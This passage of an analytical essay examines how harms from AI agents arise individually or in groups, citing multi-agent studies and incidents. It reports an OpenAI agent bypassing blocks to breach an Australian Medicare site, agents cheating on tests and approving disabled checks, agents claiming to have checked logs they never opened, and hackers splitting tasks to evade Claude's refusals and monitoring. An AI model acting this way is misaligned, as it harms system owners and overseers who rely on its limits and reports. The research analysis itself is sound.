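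The objection also depends on knowing which agent is better to install, and that depends on how the inputs will be distributed. When every prompt contained the same number, groups of Haiku completed more jobs than groups of Sol (6.00 against 5.12). When the prompts contained different numbers, groups of Sol completed more (7.25 against 6.00).

The replacement test is informative only if the tester picks the better agent in advance, for instance because it does better when tested alone. If the better agent is defined as whichever one would have avoided the harm, the test gives the same answer for every harm that some possible agent could have avoided. One can just as easily get the opposite answer by blaming any harm by a single agent on whoever failed to shut it down.

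The objection is partly right, though, because how a model behaves around other agents is part of its disposition, and developers can train it to behave better there. But foresight requires information as well as skill. A bicycle maker's purchasing agent cannot see the orders that nine other firms are about to send to the steel mill, and it would serve its owner badly if it held back its own order whenever there might be a rush.

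### One agent and a government website

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team had been using an internal model to look up public spending on medicine. The agent was repeatedly blocked and found a way around the blocks.

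Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare site and discovered that, without a password, it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

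The harm passes the first test for behavioural risk, since one agent did all of this without help from any other. The second test would require giving other models the same task on a copy of the site. Without that experiment, the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the model was the cause. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of its public products. The trouble also extended to other websites. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government sites during training and evaluation. Huamani and Burke's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the research lab Transluce traced a crude and unsuccessful attack on a US Department of Education site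 to agents that appeared to come from OpenAI.

"Safeguards" can mean changes to a model's disposition or to the architecture around it. Training a model to stop when a website refuses it access changes its disposition, while a filter that blocks the agent's requests is part of the architecture and leaves the disposition alone. Either might have prevented the breach, and so might repairing the hole in the Australian server. But the third test does not make the harm systemic, because there were no other agents to rearrange. The risk can be behavioural even if an architectural change would have prevented the harm.

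Human institutions also performed badly. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, until 10 September, when it wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), describes the incident as significant less for the immediate damage than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness. This is a serious weakness in how a company and a government communicate, but it would have existed even if no two AI systems had ever interacted.

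### The same mistake a million times

Suppose a million copies of one model, each talking to a different person, wrongly say that a medicine is safe at double the usual dose. One in 10,000 of these people takes the double dose and suffers liver damage, so 100 people are harmed.

This risk is behavioural rather than systemic, despite its scale and the fact that every copy makes the same mistake. *E* is zero because each copy would have harmed its own user even if the other 999,999 had never existed. A better model would remove the harm, but rearranging the copies would not, since they have no contact with one another. As with the wild orders for steel, the copies' similarity makes the outcome more extreme without changing the expected number of patients harmed.

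The answer changes if the patients compete for something. Suppose all 100 fall ill in the same city on the same weekend, and its hospitals have 60 suitable beds. Forty patients go without treatment and get much worse. If the cases had been spread over a year, everyone would have had a bed. The 100 liver injuries are still behavioural harm, but the extra suffering of the 40 is systemic, because it happens only when many copies fail together. A better model would prevent both harms. If residents used several different models, fewer would probably receive the bad advice at the same time, which would ease the bed shortage even if each model were just as likely to be wrong.

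In the most extreme cases, the advice is fine for each person separately. A million copies might each recommend the coast road because it is the fastest. Any one driver who follows the advice alone saves ten minutes, but if all of them follow it, they end up in a traffic jam. Then *H*₁, *H*₂ and the rest are all zero, and *E* is the whole harm. To classify a harm from many copies of one model, we therefore need to know whether the damage from one copy's answer depends on how many others give the same answer.

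### An agent that cheats only in company

Some harms depend on both the model and the architecture. In Vaid's experiments, which all used the same OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated on a programming task when they worked alone. When the team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. When the record showed only honest work, 4% cheated.

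Most of this harm is systemic by the first test, since it rarely occurs when the agent works alone. It also nearly disappears when the same agents see different things. But replacing the model also prevents it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time.

The harm can't be divided into one share due to the model and another due to the record, because it takes both a model that will copy cheats and a record that has a cheat in it. Showing the agents only honest work removes 90 of the 94 percentage points, and switching to Opus removes all 94, so the two shares would add up to almost twice the harm. *H*(*d*, *a*) is not a sum of one part that depends on *d* and another that depends on *a*, since the effect of changing either depends on the other. For example, different numbers helped Sol but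 did nothing for Haiku.

The two kinds of risk can therefore overlap, and a model's disposition can still contribute to a systemic harm. An agent's readiness to copy a cheat is part of its disposition, and testers can find it by showing a single agent a made-up record of its teammates' work. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others. Such a test measures how likely the agent is to cheat once it has seen a cheat, but not how often it will see one, which depends on the other agents and on who can read the record.

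The available measures also depend on who is acting. A company that rents its agents from a developer can't retrain them, but it can switch to another model or change what the agents see of one another's work. The developer can retrain the model but has little control over the teams of agents its customers build. Knowing how much the model and the group each contribute to the harm on average would help in choosing between these measures. A regression on results from many models in many kinds of group can estimate both contributions, as well as any effect that comes only from combining a particular model with a particular kind of group.

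## Whether safe agents make a safe group

Developers mostly test models one at a time, so anyone who uses the results to judge a group has to infer that a group of safe agents is safe. This inference works for some kinds of safety. If none of the bicycle firm's agents can place an order above €20,000, the group can't place one either. But a limit on each order doesn't limit the total. Ten agents that all obey it could still spend €200,000 in a morning and leave the firm unable to pay its staff.

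Concluding that a group of agents is safe because each agent tested safe assumes that no harm needs contributions from several agents and that each agent behaves in the group as it did when tested. Both assumptions are sometimes false.

### Harmless abilities that combine

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can together do something forbidden that neither can do alone. The proof treats an agent as a set of abilities and uses a list of rules to describe how abilities combine. A rule (*S*, *T*) means that anyone with every ability in *S* also gains those in *T*. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), contains *A* and everything that repeated use of the rules adds to it. *A* is safe when cl(*A*) contains no member of *F*, the set of forbidden abilities.

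The smallest example has three abilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and only *f* is forbidden. Its one rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*.

1. One agent has only *u*₁. The rule doesn't apply, so cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, and the agent is safe.
2. Another agent has only *u*₂. By the same reasoning, it is safe too.
3. Together they have {*u*₁, *u*₂}. Now the rule applies, the closure is {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, and the pair is unsafe.

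At the bicycle firm, *u*₁ might be permission to add a supplier to the accounts and *u*₂ permission to approve payments. An agent with only one of these permissions can't steal anything, but two agents with one each can add a fake supplier and pay it. Companies split these duties between employees to prevent this fraud, but the split protects them only if the employees don't collude.

The problem can arise only if some rule has at least two preconditions. If every rule had just one, anything the pair could reach could also be reached by one agent alone, so checking the agents separately would be enough.

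As Spera acknowledges, the mathematics is deliberately simple, and logicians and security researchers have long known the same pattern. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how common such combinations are. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks for tool-using AI, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several earlier steps jointly. These were ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. This suggests that joint preconditions are common in everyday work, but does not measure how often they lead to anything dangerous. The 42.6% figure also relies partly on an automated rule for identifying joint preconditions, which Spera plans to check on two more datasets.

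The theorem also covers only what two agents could do together, not whether they would do it. Spera concludes that better components can't repair the failure. That is true if agents are only sets of abilities, but a real agent that refused to pay unfamiliar suppliers would stop the theft. The same framework offers a quick way to check a group, by pooling its members' abilities and working out the closure. Writing the rules is harder, because nobody has a complete list of what language models can do with one another's output.

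Some combinations of individually safe agents are known to be harmful. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes experiments that split private information among several agents so that no single agent could reveal it. An adversary could still infer the information by combining answers that were innocuous separately. Leaks fell when each agent reasoned about what the questioner might be after, but the agents also became noticeably less useful to honest users. Letting the agents consult one another before answering gave a better balance between privacy and usefulness.

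A real attack of this kind has also occurred. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, recounts how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude for espionage. The hackers had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other copies of Claude. Splitting the work this way got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. People planned that combination, so the case is weak evidence that agents would arrive at one by accident. Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that would each accept human correction can form a group that does not.

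### One agent or a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model across 12 tasks. In every task, the most profitable solution conflicts with the most ethical one. The main results are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which is now several generations old.

Ten of the tasks asked for a consulting proposal. The team modelled each on conduct for which US federal agencies had taken action against companies or individuals. In one, a bank wants to earn more from its most profitable borrowers, often poorer households and members of minorities who keep extending their loans. (Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending.) The agents in the group had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and communicated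 by email. A communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the list of roles and simulated a discussion among them before writing, which made it less likely that role-playing alone would explain any difference between its proposals and the group's.

The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories drew more views. The second had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

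Each solution got a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. For the software, the ethics score depended on the share of false articles recommended or sepsis cases missed. For the proposals, AI graders applied principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The proposals' ethics score therefore measures how closely they follow Anthropic's own standard, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that it measures ethics in general.

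On average, the teams achieved better business results than the single agents but behaved less ethically. One of the starkest differences was in the bank's case, where, according to Shen and colleagues, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. In one example, the single agent refused to exploit vulnerable borrowers and suggested financial-health programmes instead. A team proposed to find customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, sell them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and prepare documents to defend the plan to regulators.

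Single agents refused more often than teams did. When some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the job. Because a refusal gets close to full marks for ethics, refusals might have explained the whole difference in scores, so the researchers compared only the proposals that did what the client asked. The gap in the consulting tasks fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the graders' original seven-point scale, which left about 78% of it.

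AI graders might also be swayed by cautious wording. As a check, crowdworkers rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. They had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the plan, however politely it was written. They gave the single agents' proposals 0.72 on average and the teams' 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. The gap was somewhat smaller but still large. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so it isn't known how much raters would have agreed.

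Dividing up the work caused part of the problem. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most dubious articles first. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 88% were false, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. The ranking looks more like a bug than a bad decision, but an agent that wrote both parts would have had a better chance of noticing it.

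In other runs, agents noticed a problem, but this did not change the outcome. Colleagues ignored these agents' emails and left them off later ones. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. Agents trained to be helpful also helped one another, so they added warnings to a colleague's unethical plan instead of looking for a different one, as a single agent would have.

### What a newer model changed

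Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when acting as an agent. A better model might raise every score by the same amount and leave the gap between single agents and teams as it was. Or it might help teams in particular. To tell these apart, they fitted the equation

score = baseline + *β*₁ · team + *β*₂ · new + *β*₃ · (team × new).

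Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, "new" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1, and the baseline is the score of a single Opus 4.1 agent. The equation can be read off one case at a time:

- A team of Opus 4.1 agents scores *β*₁ more than the baseline. For ethics *β*₁ is negative, so it is the penalty for working in a team.
- A single Opus 4.5 agent scores *β*₂ more than the baseline, which is the effect of the upgrade on an agent working alone.
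- A team of Opus 4.5 agents scores *β*₁ + *β*₂ + *β*₃ more than the baseline. Its penalty compared with a single Opus 4.5 agent is *β*₁ + *β*₃.

The upgrade leaves the penalty unchanged if *β*₃ is zero and removes it if *β*₃ equals −*β*₁. For the consulting tasks, *β*₁ was −0.483 and *β*₃ was +0.438, so the penalty shrank to 0.045. The table gives the ethics scores that the equation implies, relative to a single Opus 4.1 agent.

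| Task | Team, Opus 4.1 | Single agent, Opus 4.5 | Team, Opus 4.5 | Team penalty, Opus 4.1 | Team penalty, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.021 | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis triage | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.017 | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | +0.213 | +0.071 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In consulting and sepsis triage, the penalty almost disappeared. In news recommendation, the upgrade improved single agents and teams equally, so the penalty stayed the same, but the Opus 4.5 team still scored higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent. The penalty is useful for choosing between one agent and a team, but whether a team is safe enough depends on its actual score.

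Shen and colleagues read the consulting and sepsis results as a sign that the upgrade acted on teams specifically, but some of the narrowing between teams and single agents could reflect a general improvement that only the teams had room to show. In consulting, single Opus 4.1 agents averaged 5.75 out of 7 even when they did what the client asked, and nearly 7 when they refused. The upgrade raised the teams' scores by about half the scale, and the single agents' scores could not have risen that much.

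As bad behaviour declined in the consulting tasks, the teams' lead over single agents in business score also fell, from 0.550 to 0.062, removing most of the commercial reason for using a team. Despite the improved averages, teams of Opus 4.5 agents still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores, notably for a car plant and an election campaign. In the software tasks, the ethics scores of Opus 4.5 agents still fell as the number of agents rose from one to eight.

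### Other models and other organisations

Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, showed a gap between single agents and teams about as large as Opus 4.1's, but Shen and colleagues found no such general gap in OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-4.1's single agents scored about as low on ethics as its teams did, so the missing gap is not a sign of safety. A model that behaves badly alone has less room to get worse in a team. GPT-5 mini's teams were ineffective because their agents often failed to send emails in the right format. Because Anthropic's constitution is not OpenAI's standard, the researchers also graded the GPT models by OpenAI's own published rules for model behaviour. Under those rules, single agents and teams differed in only some scenarios, including the bank's.

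Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, varying the chain of command, the mix of specialists and generalists, who could email whom, and the share of agents told to ignore ethics. That share clearly affected the results, while most other features had weak effects. Hierarchies, and groups in which everyone reports to one central agent, scored slightly lower for both business and ethics.

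This suggests that rearranging a group may do little to make it safer. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, argue that arrangement has a much stronger effect. They found that changing only the order in which agents with the same ethical constraints spoke could greatly alter the outcome. Their agents took turns and read what earlier ones had said, so an early speaker could influence everyone after it. In the consultancies, agents exchanged emails over several rounds and the same role always wrote the proposal, which may be why the contact lists mattered less.

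All 90 organisations divided the task among agents with different roles. The finding is a good reason not to expect much from a new organisation chart, but it is weaker evidence about measures that change the division of work itself, such as making one agent responsible for the whole result.

### Does alignment carry over?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, concludes from this kind of research that a model's alignment would not necessarily carry over to a group of models, nor a group's alignment to a society in which it deals with people and institutions. This would be true even if human values provided a stable target for alignment and someone could guarantee that a complex model meets that target in all circumstances, both of which Großmann doubts. On this view, alignment has to be established again at each level.

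Großmann cites the work of Shen's and Bajaj's teams, as well as a study of how opinions spread. In that study, pressure to conform pushed a population of agents towards the opposite of the view each would have held by default. In another experiment, agents shared a cooperative goal, but private messages led some to pursue conflicting aims without being told to collude.

Großmann concedes that these studies define alignment in different ways and that none shows that its agents were perfectly aligned at the start. Opus 4.1, for example, had flaws before it joined any team, so a critic can say that the team merely exposed them. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups, but they can't show what perfectly aligned agents would do.

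Whether perfectly aligned agents make a safe group depends on what "perfectly aligned" means. If it means that an agent never contributes to a bad outcome in any group, then a group of such agents is safe by definition, but nobody could certify an agent without knowing every group it might join. If it means that an agent meets a standard set in advance, such as being honest and following instructions, testers can check for it, but agents that pass may still do harm together. For example, the nine agents choosing between two servers would have lost some jobs on average even if each had cared only about the group's total. Großmann prefers a standard set in advance because otherwise people could call any harm misalignment after the fact.

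Großmann overstates the case by writing that alignment "does not compose". In the consulting tasks, Opus 4.5's alignment carried over to the group almost completely, at least on average. Shen and colleagues write that alignment does not compose "by default", which fits their results better.

A group can also be more reliable than its members. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system in which software ensures that the agents checking work see different information from those producing it. Given an impossible task, the system first tried to fabricate an answer. Over five rounds it moved towards refusing and suggesting alternatives, although no agent had instructions to do so. This was a single task, but it suggests that a group may be safe even if its agents are imperfect.

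### Will better models close the gap?

The problem may fade as models improve. The change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 supports this, as does some work on newer models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) studies agents that share codebases and markets. In one experiment, agents had conflicting instructions about which programming language a shared codebase should use. Anderson reports that they often escalated and even attacked one another with self-replicating malware. But according to a LessWrong post on the paper, agents running on the newer Mythos 5 recognised that the others weren't hostile. They held a tournament to see whose version ran best, and the losers gave way.

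That outcome is much better for the group, but the losing agents reached it by abandoning their users' instructions. It is also unclear whether Anthropic trained the model to cooperate. If it did, the improvement came from training for group behaviour, and making each agent better on its own would not have produced it.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in small teams. Each of the five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests on resisting a teammate's unsafe request and every test on reporting misconduct. The newest models differ greatly, though, in how well they hold up in larger teams.

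The researchers then tested larger teams. In one task, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required software test. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. It agreed in 8% when one teammate asked and fifteen others stayed neutral, so the increase came from teammates' support for the request rather than the size of the team. Claude Fable 5.1 went from never agreeing to agreeing in 11% of runs when sixteen teammates were in favour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon never agreed.

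Another task required the model to check its teammates' logs, one of which had incriminating entries deleted. The researchers counted how often a model opened only some logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about all the logs. The two Claude models never did this with one or four teammates, but did it in 21% of runs with eight and 74% with sixteen. Argon did it in 6% of runs with sixteen teammates, while Astra and Sol opened every log.

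These results partly support the reply, since some models avoided the failures completely. But the models that failed had looked just as good as the others at reporting misconduct in small teams. Newer models don't necessarily behave better in teams either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found no clear trend in the gap between teams and single agents across five Anthropic models of increasing capability.

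Better models will probably close many of the gaps that developers measure and train against, but greater capability alone is a weaker reason for optimism. In Spera's framework, adding an ability never shrinks the set of things a group can reach, so more capable agents have at least as many dangerous combinations open to them. Some failures may also have simpler fixes than a better model. In control tests of the log-checking task, Wu and colleagues found that the flagship models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log. A company could train its agent to open every log, or have its software reject any report filed before the agent has done so.

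## Failures that many systems share

Ten purchasing agents that run on one model can fail together without exchanging a message. Even models trained separately by different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so a firm that switches supplier to avoid a rival's errors may find its new model makes them too.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two causes of shared mistakes. Suppose five banks each train a lending model on the same records of past borrowers. Training involves random choices, so the five models differ slightly. If one model rejects a good borrower because of an unlucky training run, another will probably accept her. But if the records contain nobody like her, all five models lack the information they need to assess her.

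If one borrower in 1,000 is creditworthy for some unusual reason, a random sample of 1,000 records has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including no such borrowers. Every bank whose model is trained on those records may then turn them down. Training more models on the same records doesn't help, but collecting 5,000 records cuts the chance of missing the group to 0.7%.

Competing developers train their language models on overlapping parts of the public internet, so the models may well share gaps of this kind. The studies below measure how similar the models' errors are, but they don't establish the cause.

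### Errors that don't average out

Shared errors matter most when an outcome depends on the combined actions of many agents. A share price, for instance, responds to the sum of everyone's orders. If traders misjudge a company independently, some buy too much, others sell too much, and the mistakes largely cancel.

Suppose *N* agents make errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two agents have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average error is the sum of the covariances of all *N*² pairings, divided by *N*². In *N* of these pairings an agent is paired with itself, and each contributes *σ*². The other *N*(*N* − 1) pairings involve two different agents, and each contributes *ρσ*². So the variance is

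[*Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *N*² = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

As more agents join, the term divided by *N* shrinks towards zero, but *ρσ*² doesn't depend on *N*, so adding similar agents can't bring the total below *ρσ*².

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for language models making trading decisions, the variance for a single model is 0.021 and the floor is 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The table applies the formula to these figures.

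| Number of agents | Variance of the average, with the measured floor | Variance of the average, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

Averaging the answers of a thousand of these agents reduces error about as much as averaging the answers of two independent agents. The first ten of the thousand provide nearly all of that reduction.

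The last row is an extrapolation, since Ross and colleagues checked the formula only on groups of two to eight drawn from their small set of models. The floor also changes with *ρ*. Adding agents that err in different ways would lower the average correlation and therefore the floor.

### Do more capable models err more alike?

To find out what drives the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and they averaged its answers. They then subtracted the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained and correlated the remainder between each of the 21 pairs of models.

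Failures were more strongly correlated between pairs of more capable models. This held whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by users' votes in blind comparisons. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies would not address the main cause of correlated failures.

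Seven models are a small sample for that conclusion. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can shift six data points, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The paper lists at most two models from any company, so no more than three of the 21 pairs shared a maker. With so few of these pairs, a moderate effect of the maker could easily go unnoticed.

Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the price gap, so the leftover trading isn't necessarily error. Two models that both reacted sensibly to a price trend or an analyst's opinion would count as correlated, and the researchers say that this part of a model's behaviour can be well reasoned. The more capable models might also look more alike partly because their answers are steadier. Averaging five answers leaves some random variation, which weakens the measured correlation, and it leaves more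 for an erratic model than for a steady one.

Even if correlation rises with capability, the floor may not, because it is the product of *ρ* and *σ*², and a better model may make smaller errors. If an upgrade doubled *ρ* from 0.3 to 0.6 but cut *σ*² by three-quarters, the floor would fall by half. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only when the increase in correlation outweighs the reduction in variance, but their regression tests only the correlation.

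### The same traders with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues next put models into a simulated market for a single share. Financial regulators have also worried about similar trading agents in this setting. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders were language models that received a noisy estimate of the true value, and the rest bought and sold at random. The researchers measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

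Replacing random traders with language models steadily reduced the tracking error, even though every language-model trader in a given market ran on the same model. Correlation alone did no harm in these markets, because when all the language-model traders bought an underpriced share together, the price reached the right level sooner. With no random traders left, the tracking error was about 1.33 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and about 2.10 for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, apparently because Sonnet placed smaller orders in response to the same mispricing.

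The researchers then showed every trader eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the models still beat the random traders. When all eight falsely claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high, the price tracked the true value worse the more language models a market had. With only language models trading, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order had moved the price in the right direction under the generic comments, but under the false ones only 68% of Gemini's orders did, along with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Sonnet's.

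This shows how the same similarity can steady a market or wreck it, depending on the quality of the information. It is weaker evidence of how easily the damage would happen, because the false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured obedience. A trader who believed the comments would have aimed for the wrong price even if no other agent had believed them. To separate the effect of a shared falsehood from that of falsehood in general, one could tell half the agents that the estimate was too high and the other half that it was too low. Ross and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

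They also ran each condition only three times with the commentary and five times without it. They never varied the number of traders, so the simulations don't test whether the floor persists as a market grows. Each market contained only one model, so the simulations also don't compare markets with higher and lower correlation between models. The claim in the paper's title therefore combines two separate results. Capable models traded more alike in the 64 scenarios, and traders with identical information did badly when it was false, but no simulation shows a market getting riskier because its models improved.

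### How often models give the same wrong answer

Much larger samples exist outside finance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the results of multiple-choice tests to see how often two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. They analysed two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
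|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher between more accurate models, which supports the trend that Ross and colleagues found. But with hundreds of models to compare, a shared maker did raise agreement, by about two percentage points on HELM and nearly seven on Hugging Face. A shared underlying design added another seven or eight on Hugging Face. Changing supplier should therefore help a little, but it doesn't guarantee different errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

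Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro found no sign that people on the forecasting site Metaculus had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT's release, but the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect.

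However, a figure like 0.77 is hard to interpret. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who shared only ignorance and answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their forecasts would be compared with the same outcomes.

### Which baseline to use

The multiple-choice results have the same problem. Some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are tempting, so two models may fail together for the same reason that two unrelated students do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this.

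In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, then predicts how often the models would agree if nothing else connected them. Only agreement beyond that prediction counts as monoculture. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim's team, so the reanalysis is partly a correction of Garg's own earlier work.

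The correction can hide shared failures because it relies only on models' wrong answers to identify hard questions. If all the models have the same blind spot, the questions that expose it look difficult, and the baseline attributes the shared failure to that difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, hardly any excess agreement remained. As they added models from other companies, the difficulty estimates changed and excess agreement among the OpenAI models began to reappear. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

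The HELM models may therefore err independently once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be too similar for the method to detect excess agreement. The Hugging Face models are more varied, and some excess agreement remained among them. They also fell into clusters that matched their origins better than their skills. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among these models.

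The right baseline depends on what the answer is for. Ten oversized orders in one morning will empty a steel mill's warehouse whether the agents shared a flaw or the price notice would have confused anyone. To decide how much stock to hold back, the mill therefore needs the plain correlation, unadjusted for difficulty. A bicycle maker wondering whether a different model would have avoided the mistake needs the adjusted correlation, because switching models won't help much if the notice confuses them all.

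### Alike in style but not in approach

People who use similar models don't necessarily end up doing similar work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 programs submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Many of these programs set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, after a joke in a Douglas Adams novel, and its popularity grew about four times as fast after ChatGPT's release. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42.

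Burtch compared the programs in each contest by their literal text and by their method. The text became more alike after ChatGPT's release, especially in variable names and in the routine code for loading and plotting data. Contestants' choices of machine-learning algorithm did not converge, and their methods overall stayed about as varied as before. The pattern was the same among contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of newcomers doesn't explain it. Contests with more AI-written comments did have slightly more similar methods, which hints at some convergence, but the association was about half as strong as for text.

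Burtch's explanation is that people tell an AI assistant which method they want and let it settle the details. If so, the finding depends on what people delegate. Kaggle contestants have a strong reason to stand out, because a copied approach is unlikely to win. Someone who only wants a bug fixed may leave the method to the model, as the bicycle firm does when its agent chooses a supplier.

Shared details are sometimes harmful. If thousands of programs load data with the same faulty routine, they can all fail on the same file. Other shared details are harmless, such as everyone in a contest using the number 42.

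### When a better tool makes both firms worse off

Sharing a tool can do harm even if nothing goes wrong with it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. Suppose two bicycle makers each want one mechanic from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator, whose judgement is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

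The theorem has two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent lists disagree about the best candidate, the first candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. A firm that picks second must also do better on average when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate list. Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose regardless of what the other does. Yet both firms would do better if neither used it.

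Write *F* for the expected value of the first hire and *S* for that of the second. The subscripts show who used the algorithm (*A*) or a human (*H*), so *S*ₐₕ, for example, is the value of the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used its evaluator. The proof imagines that one firm already uses the algorithm and asks what the other should do as the algorithm improves:

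1. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, the other firm prefers its evaluator. When it picks second, the evaluator gives it a fresh opinion, while the algorithm offers only its own second choice.
2. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm.
3. At some accuracy in between, the firm is therefore indifferent, so *F*ₐ + *S*ₐₐ = *F*ₕ + *S*ₐₕ. The left side is also the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm.
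4. If both used humans, the total would be *F*ₕ + *S*ₕₕ. This is larger, because a firm picking second does better behind a less accurate rival.
5. A slightly better algorithm breaks the tie in its own favour, but the total is still lower than with two humans.

If a firm's rival uses a human, the firm always gains by using the algorithm, because the algorithm is more accurate and the two lists are independent either way. So both firms adopt it.

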